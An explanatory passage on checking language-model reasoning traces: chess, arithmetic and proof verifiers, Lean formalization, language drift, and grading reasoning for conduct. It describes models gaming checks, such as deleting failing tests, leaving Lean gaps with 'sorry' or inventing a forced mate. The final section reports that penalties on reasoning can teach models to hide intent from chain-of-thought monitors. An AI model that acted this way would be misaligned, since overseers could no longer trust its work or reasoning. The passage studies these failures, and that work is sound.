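Suppose Stockfish puts Black 4.50 pawns ahead after Rxf4. The paper converts an advantage of $c$ hundredths of a pawn into a win rate of $100/(1+e^{-0.00368208c})$ per cent, which here is 84.0%. The claimed win rate is 3.0 points too high and scores 0.70, and the claimed advantage is 1.30 pawns too low and scores 0.59. If the queen's recapture matches the engine's line but the next move does not, the continuation scores 0.4. The capture and the final choice score 1 each. There is no check or mate to report, so the average for this candidate omits those two claims and is 0.74.

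The sample's two numbers are inconsistent, since 3.20 pawns converts to about 76%, not 87%. The verifier would not detect this directly, because it compares each number only with the engine's.

### The reward and its shifting weights

The total reward for a response is

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k r_k .$$

$R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the correct output format. $R_{\text{acc}}$ is a small neural network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance of winning after the chosen move. The last term is a weighted sum of the claim scores $r_k$, with weights $w_k$ that sum to 1. The team set $\lambda$ to 1.

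The weights change during training. For each kind of claim, the program keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of recent scores and sets

$$w_k \propto e^{(1-\mu_k)/T},$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. It also applies a minimum weight, so that no kind of claim drops out. With $T = 1$, a claim type averaging 0.05 gets about 2.6 times the weight of one that is always right. Reporting checks was easy to learn, and its weight soon fell from one seventh to the minimum of 0.05. Continuations were the hardest, and their weight rose to 0.24.

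The team ran Stockfish on every position before training began, so checking claims lengthened each training step by only about 3%. But GRPO still uses a single reward for each response, so a false claim about a capture also lowers the reward for the true claims around it.

### Better moves with worse analysis

The test positions come from chess puzzles in which one move is clearly better than the rest, and they have an average of 27 legal moves. Kim and colleagues compared three versions of each model: one only fine-tuned on the layout, one further trained with reinforcement learning on format and move quality, and one trained with the full VPS reward.

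| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Continuation overlap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layout only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome only | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.183 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B | VPS | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.376 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Layout only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome only | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.330 | 0.312 |
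| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | VPS | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.362 | 0.985 |

Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move rated highest in its own trace. Outcome-only training more than doubled Qwen3-8B's accuracy, but the average error of its win-rate claims, measured against Stockfish, rose from 31 to 45 percentage points, and it chose a move other than its top-rated one much more often. The Llama model's reasoning deteriorated even more. VPS matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in both models and left their reasoning better than it had been before reinforcement learning.

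In one position, the outcome-only model chose a rook check, Rd1+, and claimed a win rate above 99.99% and a forced mate in ten moves that did not exist. It gave almost the same text for the alternatives, changing only the first move. The VPS model compared three distinct moves, gave plausible win rates of about 82%, and picked the strongest, Rxd8.

Some of the measured decline comes from missing claims rather than false ones. The team counted a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, and a missing or broken trace as inconsistent. After outcome-only training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a win-rate error of 1.0 (100 points) and a consistency of 0, as expected if it had stopped stating win rates. It still found the best move 54.6% of the time. Missing claims are as unhelpful as false ones to someone auditing the reasoning, but they are a different failure from the "actively incoherent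 reasoning" that the paper describes.

The improvement under VPS also started from a low base. Qwen3-8B's stated win rates were still off by 22 points on average, more than twice the error at which a claim gets no reward. It described captures correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 39.9% before reinforcement learning and 21.5% after the outcome-only version. These are basic mistakes, since captures are visible on the board. A consistency of 0.978 means the model nearly always follows its own ratings, whether or not they are right.

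The evidence that VPS does not reduce accuracy is stronger. At all three Qwen sizes and in the Llama model, accuracy with VPS was within one percentage point of the outcome-only figure.

Outcome-only training does not always harm the reasoning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) also rewarded a Qwen model only for its answers to chess questions. When they first fine-tuned the model on single best moves, reinforcement learning led to traces that often disagreed with the chosen move. When they instead used lines of four to six moves that ended in an evaluation, the traces mostly agreed with the move, and the model played about as well. In both cases, false statements about the board became rarer, although the reward did not penalise them.

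The fine-tuning data cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ, since the traces that Kim and colleagues used also contain continuations and evaluations. The studies also used different measures. Dionisopoulos and colleagues had a language model judge whether the trace and the move agreed, while the VPS figures come from checking specific claims against an engine.

### Which parts of the method matter

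The shifting weights made only a modest difference in the main setting. They helped more when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on a million positions instead of 10,000, so that the model had learned more chess before reinforcement learning. In that setting, the win-rate error was 18.7 points with shifting weights and 22.0 with fixed weights.

The team also tried replacing the verifier with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that scored each trace for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Training took about 25% longer. A stronger model, GPT-4o, gave the resulting traces an average of 2.25 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for VPS. The model trained this way often produced informal, think-aloud text, which GPT-4o-mini may have scored as careful reasoning.

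These ratings are probably too favorable to VPS. When rating clarity, the judge is told to credit explicit evaluations and win rates, which the VPS layout always requires. When rating relevance and completeness, it is told to ignore whether the numbers are accurate. The comparisons with Stockfish are better evidence.

### The same test on school arithmetic

On GSM8K, the verifier checked whether each written calculation was true and whether the final answer matched the result of the working. The team trained two 0.6-billion-parameter models, a reasoning model and its base version.

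| Model | Training | Right answers | True calculations | Answer matches working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Layout only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning | Outcome only | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Reasoning | VPS | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| Base | Layout only | 0.528 | 0.669 | 0.851 |
| Base | Outcome only | 0.721 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| Base | VPS | 0.722 | 0.974 | 0.958 |

As in chess, outcome-only training made the final answer less likely to match the working, and this happened in both models. The damage was more limited than in chess, though, because the share of true calculations fell only in the base model.

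Checking only one of the two properties improved both to some extent. The share of true calculations reached 0.863 even when the team rewarded the reasoning model only for right answers and for answers that matched the working. This makes sense because working that must end in the right number leaves less room for arithmetic errors.

An arithmetic check is much easier to satisfy than a person who reads the problem. DeepMind's face-mask solution, for example, would get a full score from this verifier because the nonsense is in the words, which the verifier doesn't check.

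### Whether the claims produce the move

The claims in a trace could be true and still have no effect on the model's move. To test this, Kim and colleagues altered the traces and recorded how often the model then gave a different move. When they changed the order of the candidates' win rates, the VPS model changed its move in 93.6% of positions and the outcome-only model in 41.5%. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%.

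The VPS model's answer therefore depends on the win rates it writes. This is expected, because one of its rewards is for choosing the move with the highest win rate. The test does not show where the win rates come from. The model might work them out from the continuations it has written, or it might choose a move internally and then give that move the highest win rate. Changing the win rates would change the answer in either case.

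The accuracy figures give some support to the second possibility. The outcome-only model found the best move just as often even though its written analysis was far worse, so a model of this size evidently does not need sound written analysis to choose moves this well.

Many other tasks may be similar. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 puzzles and reasoning tasks with outcome rewards. They measured how much the answer depended on the trace by cutting the trace short and asking for the answer early. This dependence decreased on 19 tasks. On 17, it became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the trace alone. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well, so the trace contributed little.

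Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few dozen or a few hundred traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which made traces more informative and more influential while accuracy stayed about the same. These rewards need no engine or database of facts, but they do not check whether anything in the trace is true.

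### Where an exact checker exists

VPS needs a reliable source to check claims against, which can be an engine or a set of recorded annotations. *VideoVera* (2026) applies the idea to questions about videos by comparing the content and order of a model's steps with annotations such as object positions, camera poses and the times of actions. The verifier can check only annotated facts, and a fixed list of required steps may also penalise a sound argument that uses different steps.

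Image tasks show a weaker version of the split between answers and reasoning. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), a model learned to draw boxes around objects in pictures and was rewarded only for the position of the box. Its accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points, but the share of samples in which it drew a correct box and named the wrong object also rose, from 4.01% to 4.98%.

Logic allows a stricter check than any of these. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. A translation step puts the premises and the statement into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The model then writes three separate reasoning paths. The first argues that the statement is true and the second that it is false, and each includes a Lean proof if it claims to succeed. The third argues that the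 premises prove neither the statement nor its negation.

In one of the paper's examples, the premises imply that a man called Elian is experienced and therefore cannot be both unrefined and sophisticated. He is sophisticated, so he is not unrefined. He must either be unrefined or have good taste, so he has good taste. Another premise rules out having both good and bad taste. The statement "Elian has bad taste" is therefore false, and the second path contains a Lean proof of this.

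Unlike VPS, VeriLogic sends the credit for each path to the text of that path. Every token receives

$$A_{\text{token}} = A_{\text{response}} + \lambda A_{\text{path}},$$

where the first term depends on the final answer and format, and the second on the path's verdict, its proof and their agreement with the final answer. If the correct answer is "true" and the model gives it, but its proof fails, the first path gets credit for the verdict and none for the proof or for consistency.

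Accuracy depended on where the credit went. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 92.7% with the response-level reward alone and 93.7% with path-level credit added. It fell to 90.8% when the team spread each path's credit over the whole response, and to 72.8% when it swapped the credit between the "true" and "false" paths.

The complete system, which can also revise failed proofs up to three times, beat the strongest alternative by 1.83 points with Qwen3-8B, 6.39 with Qwen3-4B and 5.00 with Llama-3.1-8B. Reward design explains only part of these gains. For Qwen3-8B, translating the problems into Lean raised accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0% before any training, and even training with random rewards then raised it to 91.9%.

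The proof check also leaves parts of the reasoning unverified. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from the translated premises, but not that the translation matches the original problem. Chen and colleagues point out that two failed proofs do not establish "unknown", so nothing verifies the third path. They also note that the system does not check each sentence of ordinary prose. They measured success mainly by final answers, so their results, unlike the chess results, do not show that the written reasoning became more accurate.

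### Drift in the language of the trace

In these experiments the traces mostly remained readable, even when they were wrong. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether outcome training also lets the language itself depart from ordinary usage. They define a model's drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

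where $P$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a problem $x$, and $\pi$ is the model's. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ grows without limit as the model gives vanishing probability to something that people do write.

They prove that outcome training permits unlimited drift. The proof imagines a model that always gives the best answer, but only after the trace that people would be least likely to write. It then mixes this model with the starting model:

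$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*.$$

At $n = 99$, the strange model $\pi^*$ supplies 99% of the output. As $n$ grows, the drift goes to infinity, but the expected reward never falls below its starting value because $\pi^*$ gives the best answers. A second theorem shows that ordinary fine-tuning on written examples keeps drift within a finite limit, because a model that drifted too far would predict the examples badly.

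The first theorem assumes that the reward is 1 or 0 and depends only on the final answer. A training run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, whether or not a real algorithm would follow it. The theorem also assumes that texts have limited length and that people and models give every possible text a nonzero probability. Sullivan and Koller say that outcome training makes drift possible but does not by itself cause it.

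The theorem also omits the penalty many developers apply when a model moves away from its starting point. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that an agent trained with such a penalty kept its outputs varied and continued to improve its scores after an otherwise similar run without the penalty had stalled, though "drift" there refers to the range of outputs, not readability. A weak penalty may not protect the content of a trace, since the chess experiments included a small one and the outcome-only models' analysis still deteriorated.

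A third theorem seems more alarming, but it proves much less than the first one for a person who wants to read the trace. For any limit on drift, some model beyond the limit earns a higher reward, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot restrict drift without restricting performance. Their definition of drift, however, covers answers as well as traces. People sometimes get the pens problem wrong, so a model that explains it in perfect English and always answers 30 has infinite drift, because it gives no probability to people's mistakes. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as a change in language.

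The team trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Other small models then tried to guess each answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, traces from outcome training were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. This was not true for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. The team therefore suggests that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour.

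The drift was mild. In a problem about a $100 dog-grooming bill with a 30% discount, the Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the correct answer, $70. Separately trained copies of the same model were also worse at following each other's traces after outcome training, which may be a problem for developers who hope to use one copy to monitor another. The team has not yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

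Rewarding claims in the trace breaks the first theorem's main assumption. A VPS model would lose reward if it stopped using the phrases that the parser recognises, so the checked claims have to stay in their expected form. The reward does not constrain the form of the text between them.

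## Mathematical proofs checked step by step

In chess and school arithmetic, software can grade the answer without reading the working. It cannot do this for a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion and the argument is what the solver has to supply. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives two positive whole numbers, *k* and *d*. It asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd number *n*, all the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are greater than *d*. The case *k* = 2 is easy. Since

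$$n^2 = \frac{n-1}{2}\cdot 2n + n,$$

the digits are $(n-1)/2$ and $n$, and both are greater than *d* once *n* is greater than $2d+1$. For example, 81 in base 18 has the digits 4 and 9. A model could write this out, add that the same argument works for every *k*, and end with the required conclusion. Its last line would be the same as that of a complete proof.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on numerical answers often write invalid proofs and also accept ones with obvious flaws. Other flaws are hard to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim in the middle of a proof can make the whole argument fail even when every later step is valid in itself.

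### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier and a check on the verifier

DeepSeek's team wanted a verifier that could find flaws without a reference solution, since open problems have none. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. In training, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

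This reward does not depend on whether the listed flaws are real. A verifier could correctly score the incomplete USAMO proof 0, list the correct calculation for *k* = 2 as a flaw, and still earn the full reward. TIPS, which also rewarded a verifier only for its verdict, produced some correct verdicts with wrong explanations.

The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's analyses. Mathematicians graded a set of analyses by whether the flaws each one reported existed and justified its score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. However, both averages came from the meta-verifier's own grades, which the verifier had been trained to raise,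 so the real improvement may be smaller.

### Rewarding a proof writer for judging its own work

The verifier's score then served as the reward for a proof writer. Before this training, a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore required a self-assessment after every proof and rewarded its accuracy too. For a response in the right format, the reward is

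$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score, and $m$ is the meta-verification grade of the self-assessment. The table gives the highest reward possible in five cases.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
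| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The writer gets some reward for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof and none for denying it. It gets far more for fixing the flaw, so the reward encourages it to look for flaws and fix them before it finishes.

This depends on the verifier being right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, the formula penalises an honest self-assessment. A writer that reports the flaw and scores its own proof 0 receives 0.76, while one that rates the proof perfect can receive 1.00.

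The verifier also gives only one score for the whole proof, and GRPO applies the resulting reward to all of the text, so the method checks steps without assigning credit to each one.

### How the loop improves all three

As the writer improves, its flaws become subtler and the verifier misses more of them. New training labels for the verifier then take mathematicians longer to produce. DeepSeek's team replaced most of that work with repeated checking:

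1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier judges every analysis that reports a flaw, again several times, and the analysis counts only if most of those judgements confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to a mathematician or out of the dataset.

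The procedure relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

Each round trains the verifier first, then uses it to initialize the proof writer. The next round's verifier is initialized from a model that can both write and check proofs. By the end, a single model writes proofs, checks them and assesses whether those checks are sound.

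Repeating an analysis can make a weak verifier much stronger. If each analysis independently had a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 analyses would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But analyses by one model are not independent, and a flaw that the model never detects will pass all 64. The loop will then label the proof as perfect and train on that label.

### Competition results and their cost

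Mathematicians marked the model's best proofs from three competitions. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it fully solved four of six and earned partial credit for another. Both scores were gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

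For these results, Shao and colleagues used a computationally intensive search. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 proofs with the highest average scores with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws, and wrote a revised proof for every pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. This continued for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. If each new proof also gets 64 analyses, a problem that takes all 16 rounds needs about 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses. The paper does not report the search's financial cost or computing time.

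In the final check, the proofs for fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own attempts. For someone who uses the proofs, knowing which ones to distrust may be nearly as useful as a higher score.

### How well other models find errors in hard proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 verifiers on proofs and solutions that three leading models had written for 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 responses. They rejected 42% of the steps for being false, lacking a proper justification or depending on an earlier mistake.

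GPT-5 was the best verifier, scoring 85.8 at judging individual steps and 69.7 at finding the first error. Both scores are harmonic means of its accuracy on correct and incorrect work, as on ProcessBench. A verifier that judged steps by tossing a coin would score 50 on the step task. PRMs did much worse than GPT-5. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM that had scored 73.5 on ProcessBench scored 32.5 at finding the first error here, and a version ten times larger scored 37.3.

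The weak verifiers failed by accepting nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it at only one point, much as the imagined USAMO proof covers only *k* = 2. The human markers objected that equality at one point does not make two polynomials identical. An open model with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Newer models have the same tendency on harder mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 model-written proofs of problems from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. Experts marked whether each proof was valid and, if not, where and why it went wrong. The table separates rejecting an invalid proof from rejecting it with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis.

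| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted, % | Invalid proofs rejected, % | Rejected with a sound explanation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

GPT-5.5 therefore gave a sound reason for rejecting little more than half of the invalid proofs. It also rejected many valid ones, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. The proofs are harder than a random sample because the team kept those on which another verifier had given inconsistent verdicts. The models predate the GPT-6 series.

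Models that wrote good proofs were not always good at checking proofs. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but often overlooked such errors in proofs by other models. Across 11 models, the better proof writers were better at rejecting invalid proofs, but some were so strict that their overall verification scores were no higher.

Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired ones, which raised its score on 94 proofs outside the training data from 61.5 to 82.1. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6. A small part of the gain came from rewarding the model's explanations as well as its verdicts, which supports DeepSeek's use of a meta-verifier.

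How a system combines repeated checks also matters. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by a small model was hardly better than one judgement, while letting the model reason for longer helped considerably. A majority vote discards a flaw flagged in only two of 16 judgements. Kong and colleagues instead accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. The share of invalid proofs that their verifier rejected rose from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs that it accepted fell by two percentage points.

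Mathematicians do not always agree on the marks either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the USAMO problems to make 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. Two experts, marking out of seven, gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one mark of each other 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 models agreed with the human marks.

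Strict checking exposes disagreements about what a proof may leave unstated. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent that examined each step separately found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs but passed only eight of eleven valid ones. One of the three valid proofs it did not pass divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but specialists in the field assume they are nonzero.

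### Lean: a program that checks every inference

Formal proof removes this kind of disagreement by making every inference explicit. In Lean, the language that VeriLogic used for its proofs, users write definitions, statements and proofs in a fixed grammar. They normally write proofs as short commands, such as an instruction to argue by induction, which Lean expands into a complete proof that specifies the rule and the earlier facts used in each inference. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each rule applies, and Lean rejects the proof if any inference fails. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such programs as sound and deterministic verifiers, meaning that they accept only valid proofs and give the same result every time.

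The flawed pens trace could not pass, because the kernel would stop at "3 × 12 = 34".

Lean has become practical for very long proofs because models can now translate them into Lean. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

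Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and that the result has 43.1 million lines. The agents started from a plan that divided the published proof into 108 milestones. Lean's kernel checked every logical step, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

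Most of the errors this exposed in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. Axiom counts 34 more notable departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces it to a proof the mathematician Walter published in 1986. The proof assumed that a construction would never lead outside a certain class of groups, but the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, to prove a new result that fills the gap.

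The theorem was true all along, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, but the published proof was wrong. The flawed pens trace has the same problem on a smaller scale. No test of the theorem's conclusion could have revealed the error in its proof, and human readers had not corrected it for forty years.

### Formal tools as a source of step labels

Most reasoning is not written in Lean, but formal tools can still help train verifiers for ordinary text. FoVer (Kamoi et al., 2025) uses such tools to train PRMs. According to *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026), a language model writes step-by-step solutions to problems that a program can check. Z3, a solver for logical constraints, labels the steps of logic problems, and Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, labels the steps of proofs. The PRM then trains on those labels.

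Z3 and Isabelle test the step itself, so the labels avoid the main fault of Monte Carlo labelling, which can mark a false step as correct because the completer later repairs it. More surprisingly, PRMs trained this way also became better at checking competition mathematics and general reasoning in ordinary language, where neither tool could have supplied labels.

Rahman and Alsharari try to explain this transfer with a bound on the PRM's error. In outline, their lemmas combine to give

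$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + \Delta + (1 + 2L)\,D + c_m .$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the PRM's expected error on new tasks, and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is its error on the training labels. $\Delta$ is the share of labels that the formal tool gets wrong, $L$ measures how sharply the PRM's scores change between similar steps, and $D$ measures how much the steps in the new tasks differ from those in training, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Only $c_m$ shrinks as the number of training examples $m$ grows, so extra data can't remove the middle terms. If the tool mislabels 1% of steps, $L$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.05, those terms add 16 percentage points of possible error.

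In practice, $D$ is probably far larger, close to 1, because steps in a formal logic exercise look very little like steps in a competition solution. The error cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out. Rahman and Alsharari report that their bounds come within a small constant factor of the errors they measured. But if the measured error is 0.3, the trivial bound of 1 is already within a factor of about three. The bound correctly separates bad labels from unfamiliar tasks as sources of error, but it does not explain why FoVer's PRMs transfer so well.

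### What a formal check leaves open

A reader still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, as with VeriLogic's translated premises. In the pens problem, "3 × 12 − 4 = 32" is true and easy to prove in Lean, but it subtracts 4 missing pens instead of 6. In advanced mathematics, the same mistake can go unnoticed in a definition many files away.

Readers also have to look for shortcuts. Lean lets a user leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or assume an extra axiom, and a model that has to produce a proof that compiles may use either. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, therefore recommends tests to run before relying on AI-written Lean code. It also mentions a soundness bug in Lean itself, the kind of fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. The post still presents the check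 as valuable. One of its examples is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had been formalised.

A model that translates a written proof into Lean may produce a different proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a translation that Lean accepts does not, for this reason, show that the original was correct. For example, a model given the flawed pens trace and the statement 3 × 12 − 6 = 30 could ignore the trace and have Lean do the calculation. Lean would accept the result even though the trace still contained errors. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the written proof.

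They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer can solve. This result concerns the task of handling every possible text, so a mathematician can still compare one particular proof with its translation. If the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even when the written proof doesn't match it. A mismatch matters to someone who wants to trust or learn from the written argument.

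Even a perfect match would concern only the proof, which is the model's answer and not its reasoning trace. A model may reach a proof through a systematic search, a lucky guess, a half-remembered article or many failed attempts, and the finished text can be identical in every case. Lean checks only that text. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier receives the submitted proof and self-assessment, so the earlier reasoning affects the reward only through what the model submits. The self-assessment covers the quality of the proof, not how the model found it. A model could therefore earn the full reward with an accurate list of its proof's strengths, even if no mathematician would recognise the reasoning before it as an argument.

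## Grading a model's reasoning for good conduct

Developers can also grade reasoning for conduct, by rewarding traces that look honest and penalising traces that plan misbehaviour. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug so that the tests pass, and it writes in its reasoning, "I could just delete the failing test". A grader could lower its reward for that line, whether or not the agent deletes the test.

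In 2023 OpenAI promoted process supervision as a way to reward reasoning that people endorse. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that strong penalties on the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. The company therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the traces of advanced reasoning models. A developer that doesn't want users to read objectionable reasoning can have a separate model summarise or clean it, which leaves the original intact. OpenAI added that light pressure can make models more capable and better behaved, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun hiding its intent.

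### The argument for leaving reasoning ungraded

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, explain why an ungraded trace might be informative. If the reward depends only on the output, training affects the trace much as it affects the network's internal activity. A model will lose reward for telling a user "I am about to mislead you", but not for writing the same sentence in a trace that no grader receives. The trace may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its output. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares such a trace to a person's private thoughts. Older chat models had no private trace. They reasoned only when a user asked them to think step by step, and this reasoning was part of the output and had to meet the same standards.

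A model might write its plans down because it needs the text as working memory, or because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Deleting a test takes almost no planning, so a monitor that catches it in the trace probably depends on the model's propensity to think out loud, which a penalty could easily change.

They allow exceptions to the recommendation. They think a developer could reasonably accept slightly less monitorable traces if process supervision greatly improved a model's conduct, and they worry that a firm commitment to preserve traces might rule out good safety methods. They also say that researchers do not yet know how much pressure a trace can take before it stops being useful, which the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 made a practical question.

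### Why conduct is riskier to grade than correctness

A penalty for writing "3 × 12 = 34" targets the error itself, because the statement is false whatever the model intended. But when a model writes "I could just delete the failing test", the developer objects to the plan, and the sentence is only evidence of it. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by leaving out the sentence. If deleting the test also earns the reward for passing, the model gets more reward by keeping the plan and leaving out the sentence.

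The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily a developer can notice them. When solvers learned to exploit correctness scores, their accuracy collapsed, and researchers could see this by checking answers. But a model that has stopped writing down its bad plans produces traces as clean as those of a model that has none. The developer can then tell the two models apart only by their actions, and developers read traces mainly because some actions are hard to judge.

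In practice, grading steps for correctness overlaps with grading them for conduct. A line that proposes hard-coding the expected test results is both a bad step in solving the problem and a plan to cheat, so a PRM trained only to recognise good steps might penalise it too. Korbak and colleagues' warning about direct pressure on traces therefore covers rewards for valid steps as well as rewards for short, well-styled or inoffensive reasoning. Some conduct can also be checked against a fact. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2 earned reward when its assessment of its own proof matched a verifier's score, though that assessment was part of its output rather than its trace.

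A grader may also judge conduct without being asked to. A language model rating the quality of work from a whole transcript might give a lower mark because the trace contains many doubts or an admission of taking a shortcut.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had received reasoning traces during the reinforcement learning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. These graders are language models that read a transcript and give it a score, which contributes to the reward. OpenAI found the error when it built a system to detect such cases automatically and ran it on past training.

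The company sent a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

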